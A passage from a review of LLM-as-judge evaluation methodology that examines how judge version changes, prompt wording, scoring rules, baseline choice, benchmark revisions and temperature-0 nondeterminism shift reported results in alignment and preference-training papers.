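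Such shifts might occur because the newer version has more information about the topic. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD, with an interval that included zero, and irrelevant notes in the same format had at least as much effect. However, the notes excluded criticism by design and covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers found. Notes written by experts might narrow the gap more.

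### How much of the turnover is noise?

The turnover figures of 37% to 59% come from single runs, and even the same judge won't pick exactly the same top 30% if it scores the proposals twice. Zhang and Yang therefore had each judge score the pool a second time. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judge | τ, old version run twice | τ, new version run twice | τ, old against new | Extra turnover in the top 30% |
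|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12 points |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 14 points |

The last column shows how much more of the top 30% changed between versions than between two runs of the same version. These figures come from a separate calculation in which total turnover was 34% to 52%, so they can't be subtracted from those in the earlier table.

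For Qwen, most of the turnover in the top 30% was noise. Rerunning the old version replaced 24% of that group, and rerunning the new one replaced 29%. For Gemma, most of the turnover came from the change of version. The Mistral figures are hard to interpret because the old version was so inconsistent and the new one gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the tie-breaking rule determines much of the top 30%. Two random selections would differ in 70% of their members, not far from the 59% in the first table.

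Human raters are inconsistent too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect.

### Why one correction formula wasn't enough

If a replacement moved only the origin, a team could score a few anchors with both versions, fit a formula and convert all its old scores. Zhang and Yang tried this for Qwen and Gemma with a straight line, fitted on 24 anchors:

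new score = γ × old score + δ

The criterion, set in advance, was that the formula should remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The formula failed for both judges. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it turned a gap of 0.06 SD into one of 0.74 SD. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fit a slope reliably. The resulting formula, 2.5 × old score − 11.67, converts an old score of 6 into 3.3 and an old score of 4 into −1.7.

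When Zhang and Yang fitted the line on more representative data, 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. For Gemma, it reached the two-thirds target in just 23% of the draws.

A line fitted on the whole pool, however, accounted for little of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. For Qwen, it reduced the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores from 1.14 points to 1.06, and for Gemma from 1.33 to 1.29. These reductions of about 7% and 3% are the basis for Zhang and Yang's statement that a single formula absorbs under 8% of item-level differences.

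This happens because the formula gives every proposal with an old score of 6 the same new score, as proposals A and B illustrate. It can correct the group's average but cannot determine which members' scores should go up or down. A slope could in principle have captured Gemma's harsher scoring of weak proposals and more lenient scoring of strong ones, but only if the old scores had separated the two groups well.

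Noise could also produce the figure of under 8%, because no formula can predict it. Zhang and Yang ran both versions again to see how closely each proposal's gap recurred. For Gemma, the gaps from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.81, so the new version did treat particular proposals differently. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so most of what the formula missed was probably chance. The figure is therefore good evidence of reordering for Gemma and weak evidence for Qwen.

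More flexible formulas did not help much. For Qwen, predicting that the new score would equal the old one gave an average error of 0.83 points, and the best of five formulas fitted on 40 anchors reduced this to 0.81. For Gemma, the same prediction was off by 1.01 points, and every formula increased the error, to between 1.20 and 1.37.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and other closed judges

Zhang and Yang repeated part of the experiment with two dated OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. The newer snapshot scored the 48 anchors lower, averaging 5.25 instead of 5.96, a drop of 0.45 SD. If a score of 6 or more counts as acceptance, the two snapshots gave different decisions on 12.5% of the anchors. On 220 pool proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and the decisions differed on 33%. The anchors therefore underestimated the shift on the pool, whereas they had overestimated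 it for Gemma.

A correction fitted on the anchors reduced disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%. The correction preserves the order of scores, so it could not change which proposals made the top 30%. That selection changed by 27% between the two snapshots, compared with 18% when GPT-5.5 scored the pool twice.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found even larger shifts in newer models. Guo had them review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. When Guo reran the same versions on a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, at most five papers switched between acceptance and rejection.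 The papers' ranking changed less than their scores. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73.

Guo also tested whether the newer judges found more faults or penalized the same faults more heavily. He removed the scores and recommendations from each version's reviews and had both versions rate both sets without seeing the papers. Replacing the older version's reviews with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The drop for Opus was also 35 points when an OpenAI model rated the reviews. After the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

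Guo's experiment shows that a judge's assessments can change, whereas the formula s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b) assumes that both versions make the same assessments z(x) and differ only in how they turn them into a score. Zhang and Yang also saw signs of this change when they had another model compare the justifications their judges wrote. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the two versions had given essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Their three categories remain useful for describing what happens to the scores, but they don't identify the cause.

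Guo's results might suggest that newer judges are always stricter. Zhang and Yang's results for Qwen already contradict that, and so does an essay-scoring experiment. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
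| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much stricter with the next, so a model family's past changes don't predict the direction of the next one. Sunkavalli used the models through Amazon's hosting service, so part of each change could come from the serving software. The correlation with human scores was almost the same for Sonnet 4.5 (0.51) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53), although Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower. Lowering every essay's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so a new judge can match its predecessor on this measure and still give scores that can't be compared with the old ones.

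Switching to a judge from a different developer tends to change rankings more. Among Zhang and Yang's open-weight judges, such a switch replaced 40% to 77% of the top 30%. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found that five judges' agreement with a human ranking of nine chatbots ranged from a τ of 0.17 to 0.89.

### The 200-call compatibility test

Zhang and Yang propose a test that a team can run before it relies on a new judge. The team scores an anchor set with both versions, which takes about 200 calls, and then asks three questions in order:

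1. Has the new judge lost resolution? The answer is yes if more than half the anchors get the same score, or if the sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart. The team should then not use the judge.
2. Has the order changed? The answer is yes if τ between the versions is lower than the τ that each version reaches with itself. The team should then rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
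3. Has the origin moved? The answer is yes if the versions disagree about acceptance on more than 10% of the anchors. The team should then fit a correction on the anchors.

The anchors must include both sound and flawed items, because a small random selection often contains too few of one kind. For judges that worked normally, 24 anchors were usually enough to reach the same conclusion as the full set. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was enough to reliably detect the four larger version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

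Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of its pool scores the same value, far above the first criterion's limit of one half. The result on the second criterion is less reliable, because when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the distance between sound and flawed anchors fell below 0.30 SD only about half the time.

The second question, about order, makes no allowance for chance, and every pair with the necessary data fails it. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within the two versions. The Qwen pair also fails, although Zhang and Yang describe it as mainly a change of origin. A team that followed the published test exactly would not have reached the third question for any of these pairs. Zhang and Yang report that their test correctly recommended a correction for the GPT pair, but the rule they fixed in advance for that trial did not include the question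 about order.

The thresholds also need more testing. Zhang and Yang settled on them after seeing results from the three open-weight pairs, then applied them unchanged to the GPT pair and to DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. V4 Pro is a more capable model than V4 Flash, not a later version. These are few cases, and only the GPT pair had a follow-up on the pool. The 12.5% disagreement for that pair is six anchors, and the test would not have recommended a correction if it had been four. Most of the data concern research proposals, and Qwen showed no clear shift on code, so a team that judges chatbot answers or harmful requests would need anchors of that kind.

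### When accuracy stays the same but verdicts change

Teams often check a new judge by measuring its accuracy against human labels, and they may conclude that the replacement makes no difference if accuracy hasn't changed significantly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report results in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that could be read as support for that conclusion. They tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and, through an API, four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). In three of their four datasets, the judge chooses between two answers, which makes these datasets closer to alignment benchmarks than proposals or essays are.

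| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Yang and colleagues ran 18 significance tests on neighbouring models in the two series, presumably one for each of the six steps on each of three pairwise datasets. After a correction for the number of tests, the only significant differences were between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between those two models. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on any pairwise dataset, and none of those differences was significant.

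The test they used, McNemar's test, looks only at items where one judge is right and the other is wrong. It asks whether the new judge corrected significantly more verdicts than it spoiled:

change in accuracy = (verdicts corrected − verdicts spoiled) / number of items

Suppose a new judge corrects 49 of the old judge's errors on LLMBar's 419 items but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by 2.1 points, and the test shows no significant difference (p ≈ 0.4), even though the two judges disagree on 89 items, more than a fifth of the total. If the new judge had corrected nine errors and made no new ones, accuracy would have risen by the same amount, but the difference would have been clearly significant (p ≈ 0.004). A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that two judges give the same verdicts. Yang and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed, so their results don't show how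 interchangeable the MiniMax releases are.

These changes matter if they favour one method. For example, the 419 items could be direct comparisons between the answers of two trained models, X and Y. If 60 of the 89 changed verdicts switched from Y to X and the other 29 switched from X to Y, X's win rate would rise by 31 out of 419, or 7.4 points, even though the judge's accuracy rose by only 2.1 points.

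In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 3.5 Flash Lite raised accuracy from 46.8% to 54.1% on one test set and from 58.8% to 62.0% on the other, but 5.7% of items went from a correct grade to a wrong one. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models hardly changed their overall accuracy, though individual grades may still have varied.

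The worst case was replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini under a prompt that asked for a grade directly, where the grades for 28.0% of items went from correct to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points on both test sets, which is possible only if the figure is a share of all items. When a second prompt had the judge answer a list of questions about each passage before grading it, the same replacement raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.1% on one test set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the other, though 11.5% of items still went from correct to wrong.

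## How far do the prompt, the baseline and the scoring rule move a result?

As the relevance-grading experiment showed, a result can depend on the prompt as well as the judge model. Researchers have also tested most other parts of a judge configuration, but they have usually measured how these affect agreement with people or rankings of chatbots, and seldom how they affect the small gaps between training methods.

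### The wording of the instructions

The AlpacaEval documentation compares several ways of asking GPT-4 which of two answers is better. Four people had voted for the better answer to each of about 650 instructions, and the table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the majority when asked in each way. The last column shows how often it chose the longer answer when the lengths clearly differed.

| Design | What GPT-4 does | Agreement | Chose longer |
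|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | Ranks the two answers | 69.2% | 68% |
| Aviary | Ranks the two answers | 69.1% | 70% |
| AlpacaFarm | Names the better answer, for five pairs at once | 66.4% | 60% |
| Vicuna | Scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins | 65.3% | 74% |

Agreement varies by only four points, but the preference for longer answers varies by 14. A training method that makes answers longer would probably gain more under the Vicuna design than under AlpacaFarm's. The designs differ in answer order and temperature as well as wording, since Aviary and Vicuna kept the answers in a fixed order and Aviary used a high temperature. With a lower temperature and random order, Aviary's agreement rose to 69.8% and its preference for longer answers to 73%. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for a short explanation before its ranking made little difference to agreement (68.6%, against 68.1%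 without).

Putting several items into one prompt may itself affect their grades. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cites evidence from search evaluation that the documents a judge grades early in a batch influence its grades for later ones.

Under Arena-Hard's standard prompt, the judge writes its own solution first. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) ran the benchmark with a prompt that forbids this. Its judges rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Their prompt also states that short answers typically score higher on correctness, which could by itself change how a judge treats length. When the judges rated one criterion per call instead of all five, the scores changed a lot but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A paper that uses either method throughout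 might reach the same conclusion, but scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

Other changes to a prompt have larger effects, as with the reworded prompt for Mistral-Small 3.2 and the reference solutions in GPT-4's maths test.

### Scores, comparisons and ties

A judge's results can also conflict when the format of its verdict changes. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), each judge scored answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions one at a time from 1 to 5, then compared them in 10,800 pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores and the comparison conflicted for 28% of the pairs.

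Wang and colleagues then tried two changes to the scoring. One was a 100-point scale. The other averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the answer gets 4.4 instead of 4. The table shows the share of pairs in conflict.

| Judge | 5 points, from text | 5 points, from probabilities | 100 points, from text | Both changes |
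|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |

Some of these conflicts are mild. If two answers both score 4 and the judge prefers one in the comparison, that counts as a conflict, although the scale may have been too coarse to show the difference. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which probably explains part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues balanced their data across score levels, so the conflict rate on an ordinary benchmark could be different. Even so, an MT-Bench average and a win rate from the same judge can plausibly rank two methods in opposite orders.

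Pairwise comparison needs a rule for verdicts that change when the answers swap places. Suppose a judge compares a model with the baseline on 100 prompts, in both orders. The model wins 20 prompts both times and loses 40 both times, and on the other 40 the verdict flips. The win rate is 40% if a flip counts as half a win, 20% if only wins in both orders count, and 33% if the flipped prompts are excluded. Picking one order at random for each prompt, as AlpacaEval does, would give about 40% on average.

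Wang and colleagues added up the judge's token probabilities from both answer orders and took the most probable outcome, rather than declaring a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. They then looked for contradictions in sets of four answers, such as A beating B and B beating C while C beats A. With GPT-4o, the share of sets with a contradiction fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, and agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Most of the original contradictions involved ties, so a rule that rarely produces ties was bound to produce fewer contradictions.

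AlpacaEval's own figures suggest that using token probabilities doesn't always improve a judge's agreement with people. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority 68.1% of the time when it wrote out a ranking. What appears to be the token-probability version, listed in the table under another judge's name, agreed 65.7% of the time. It chose the longer answer 61% of the time, compared with 65% for the version that wrote out a ranking. The two versions also used different prompts, so neither difference can be attributed to the probabilities alone.

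### Unreadable verdicts

When the parser could not find a verdict, Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie. This happened in 0.06% of cases with GPT-4o mini and in 0.6% to 5.2% with QwQ-32B, depending on which models and baseline they compared and whether the judge reasoned first. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, the rate ranged from 7.9% to 40.2%. The parser almost always found a verdict on correctness in GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, but it failed to find one on safety in 33% of them.

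Recording unreadable verdicts as ties pulls every win rate towards 50%. If 40% of verdicts are unreadable, a model with a true win rate of 30% gets 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%, and one with a true win rate of 40% gets 44%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. Dropping the unreadable verdicts would preserve the gap if the failures are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Readers can't correct for this when a paper leaves out its failure rate and its rule for handling failures.

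### How noisy verdicts produce an orderly ranking

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether their judges' overall verdicts followed from the five criteria. They fitted a formula to the verdicts:

overall verdict = constant + weight₁ × correctness + weight₂ × completeness + … + error

Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squares and products of the criteria. The error term, the variation that the criteria don't explain, was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. They put the average at about 55%, which matches the average of the four judges on the first set of models, but all eight combinations in their chart average about 62%.

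Not all of the unexplained variation is noise. The prompt instructed the judge to weight each criterion according to the task, but the formula uses fixed weights. Even a judge that followed the prompt perfectly, giving more weight to correctness in a maths problem and to style in a poem, would therefore leave some variation unexplained.

Arena-Hard turns such verdicts into a ranking in four steps:

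1. Convert each five-level verdict into a win, a loss or a tie, and count a strong preference three times.
2. Give each model a rating. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess, a model with rating s beats a baseline with rating b with probability eˢ / (eˢ + eᵇ). The software chooses the ratings that make the observed results most likely.
3. Repeat the calculation on 100 random resamples of the verdicts to get error bars.
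4. Convert each rating back into a predicted win rate against the baseline.

Suppose a model gets 100 strong wins, 300 slight wins, 200 ties, 250 slight losses and 150 strong losses. With ties as half a win, its plain win rate is 50%. Counting strong results three times gives it 3 × 100 + 300 + 100 = 700 wins and 3 × 150 + 250 + 100 = 800 losses, or 46.7%. Because every model faces only the baseline, steps 2 and 4 cancel out and return the same 46.7%. The weighting can change a ranking, but the ratings add no information. Circular preferences among the models can't show up either, because the models never face each other.

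For GPT-4o mini, the five criteria explained 70% of the variation in single verdicts with the simple formula, and 99.8% after the conversion to ratings. Averaging is probably the main reason. Suppose that differences between models account for only 20% of the variation in single verdicts, and that the other 80% is random. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the random part by 500:

share due to the models = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 500) = 99.2%

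The second fit was also easy to achieve. It seems to have had one data point per model for just 12 models, including the baseline, ranging from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4. A formula with six adjustable numbers will fit so few points closely. The version with squares and products has 21 adjustable numbers, so its perfect fit was almost inevitable.

Feuer and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. Their data don't establish this for Arena-Hard, because averaging removes random error. But averaging doesn't remove systematic error, such as a bias toward one model's style on every prompt, and such an error produces an equally stable ranking. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the judge applied the criteria in its prompt.

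### The baseline

A stronger baseline lowers every win rate and changes the gaps between them. Suppose two models win 90% and 92% of the time against a weak baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, switching to a baseline that beats the old one 80% of the time divides each model's odds of winning by four. The win rates become 69% and 74%, so the gap grows from two points to five.

The baseline can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, half the prompts are coding tasks and half are writing tasks. Model A is better at coding and model B is better at writing.

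| Baseline | A on coding, writing | B on coding, writing | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at coding, weak at writing | 50%, 90% | 10%, 99% | 70% | 54.5% |
| Weak at coding, strong at writing | 99%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 54.5% | 70% |

The first baseline is so weak at writing that both models nearly always beat it on writing tasks, which hides B's advantage. The second baseline hides A's advantage in the same way. The judge's verdicts are consistent, and A and B would tie if it compared them directly.

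Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the effect on real models. Five open-weight judges compared every pair among 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then treated each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only its comparisons, and checked how well that ranking matched the one from all pairs.

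The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking it produced had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, so 21 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, as the baseline, τ was 0.96 and five pairs were wrong. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. Very weak baselines lost too often to separate the other models well.

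Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how informative each baseline is by calculating how often two models get different verdicts against it. The share was 45% for o3 and 61% for o3-mini, the highest of any baseline. By their estimate, detecting a 55-to-45 advantage of one model over another would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with the best baseline, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750.

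They repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | τ with the all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.96 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) | 0.78 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.60 | 11 |

AlpacaEval 2's standard baseline is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, so its leaderboard probably contains some errors of this kind.

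Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, measured by τ, was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst, depending on the judge. (The paper's detailed tables give slightly different figures, from 0.16 to 0.30.) When all pairs were compared, τ differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion, because the range across 22 baselines will tend to be wider than the range across five judges.

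Whether a baseline is mediocre depends on which models a team is testing. For small models trained from the same SFT model, the best baseline would be about as good as they are, and GPT-4 Turbo usually isn't. Ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify poor baselines in advance. But when a paper proposes one training method as an improvement on another, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods' answers directly, without a third model.

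### What changed under the names AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval switched to version 2 on January 3, 2024, and changed four things at once:

| | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Default judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's reply | A ranking of both answers | A single token |
| Preference | Win, loss or tie | Probability between 0 and 1 |

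On March 12, 2024, the length-controlled win rate became the default metric. The 805 instructions stayed the same, but scores from the two versions don't mean the same thing. Guanaco 65B, an early open-weight model, scored 71.8% on version 1, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. On version 2, 71.8% would mean beating GPT-4 Turbo more than twice as often as losing to it.

Version 2 of AlpacaEval became the default in release 0.5 of the software, so a team that upgraded and ran its old command got the new test unless it changed a setting. Version 1 scores could also differ from one another because the leaderboard offered GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT as judges.

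New baseline answers can make results incomparable even when the baseline model stays the same. AlpacaEval was developed from an earlier benchmark, AlpacaFarm, which limited answers to 300 tokens. AlpacaEval's developers raised the limit to 2,000 and had the baseline model, text-davinci-003, answer again. They warn that results on the two benchmarks are not comparable even where the instructions are identical.

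In November 2024, before Arena-Hard changed its prompts, the project's own page, *Arena Hard Auto*, added a leaderboard with style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and o1-mini fourth. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page gives a plain average of the verdicts for the same benchmark, which puts o1-mini first and the October Claude fifth. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is second with style control and tenth without. Answers from o1-mini averaged 1,399 tokens and those from the October Claude 691, so much of the reordering probably comes from the adjustment for length.

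*Arena-Hard-Auto* v2.0 appeared around April 2025, judging by the update dates on LMArena's collection for the benchmark. It has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, while v0.1 had 500 prompts. The maintainers also replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with newer models, including GPT-4.1. Scores from v0.1 and v2.0 therefore come from different tests.

Third-party toolkits and other papers add further variants. In January 2026, the developer bzantium (2026) proposed adding Arena-Hard v2.0 to the evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills, with o3-mini as both the baseline and the default judge. O3-mini did well as a baseline in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, but here it would also judge its own answers against those of other models. The toolkit EvalScope runs AlpacaEval 2 without length control and Arena-Hard without style control. Wang and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores judged by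 GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

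## How much of a reported difference is sampling noise?

A team that runs the same test twice with the same judge configuration will usually get two slightly different scores. Chance enters in three places:

- Prompt noise comes from the choice of prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are a tiny selection of what people ask chatbots, and another 805 would have given a different win rate.
- Answer noise comes from the tested model, which may write a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next.
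- Judge noise comes from the judge, which may return a different verdict when it sees the same answers again.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 usually reduces judge noise but doesn't eliminate it when the judge is called through an API. Many teams use this setting and assume that it removes the noise entirely.

### Why a judge can change its verdict at temperature 0

A language model chooses each token at random from a list of probabilities. The temperature T changes those probabilities before the choice:

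new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a judge choosing its verdict gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "A" approaches 100%. Always taking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Some APIs also offer it through a setting called top_k, where a value of 1 discards all tokens except the most likely one.

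A seed is the starting number for the random choices. If the probabilities are the same, the same seed gives the same choices. This makes a verdict repeatable but no less arbitrary, since another seed might have given a different verdict. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They ran three small open-weight judges on their own hardware and had each one pick the best of five answers 100 times, changing only the seed. At temperature 0, their reliability measure was 1, the maximum, for every judge and benchmark. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

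APIs are less predictable because their servers handle many users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server puts more requests into each batch, and in a 2025 article that Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines found that the order changes mainly because the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The resulting differences in the judge's probabilities are tiny, but they can change the verdict if "A" and "B" are almost tied, or if two words are almost tied early in the judge's explanation.

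Software can prevent this by doing its sums the same way for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a fix for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. Only a team that hosts its own judge can use it.

Some models don't accept a temperature of 0. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of 0.

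A lower temperature can also shift the average score. If a judge prefers the team's answer with 60% probability on every prompt, the expected win rate is 60% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about the models being tested. If a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, its expected score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

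### How often verdicts flip

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites test-retest studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Scores also vary more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 answers for sycophancy, five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature, but the answers were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

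Some evaluation code doesn't set the judge's temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on the least stable items split about evenly between pass and fail. Tamba then tried five sampling configurations on three tiers of models from two providers, making 690 calls. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items remained unstable. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't indicate how often verdicts would flip across a whole benchmark. The instability matters most where a single item can decide whether a model passes.

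In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. These differences were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

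These rates are probably higher than on an ordinary benchmark, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so a preference for one position would look like judge noise. At temperature 0, one question had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected if the judge always chose the same position.

In the same data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three trials raised this to about 90%, and 11 trials raised it to 95%. Yagubyan recommends majority votes, but they can change the expected win rate, much as a lower temperature does. If a judge prefers the team's answer 60% of the time on every prompt, a majority of 11 votes will favour the team on 75% of prompts. Averaging the 11 verdicts instead would reduce the noise and keep the expected win rate at 60%.

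In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran a much larger test on the three benchmarks common in preference-training papers. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each scored the same answers from ten models ten times at temperature 0. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts. For MT-Bench, this means the runs disagreed about which of two models, if either, had scored higher on an opening question.

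| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 14.7% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If nine of ten runs give the same verdict, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, but two runs chosen at random from the ten differ 20% of the time.

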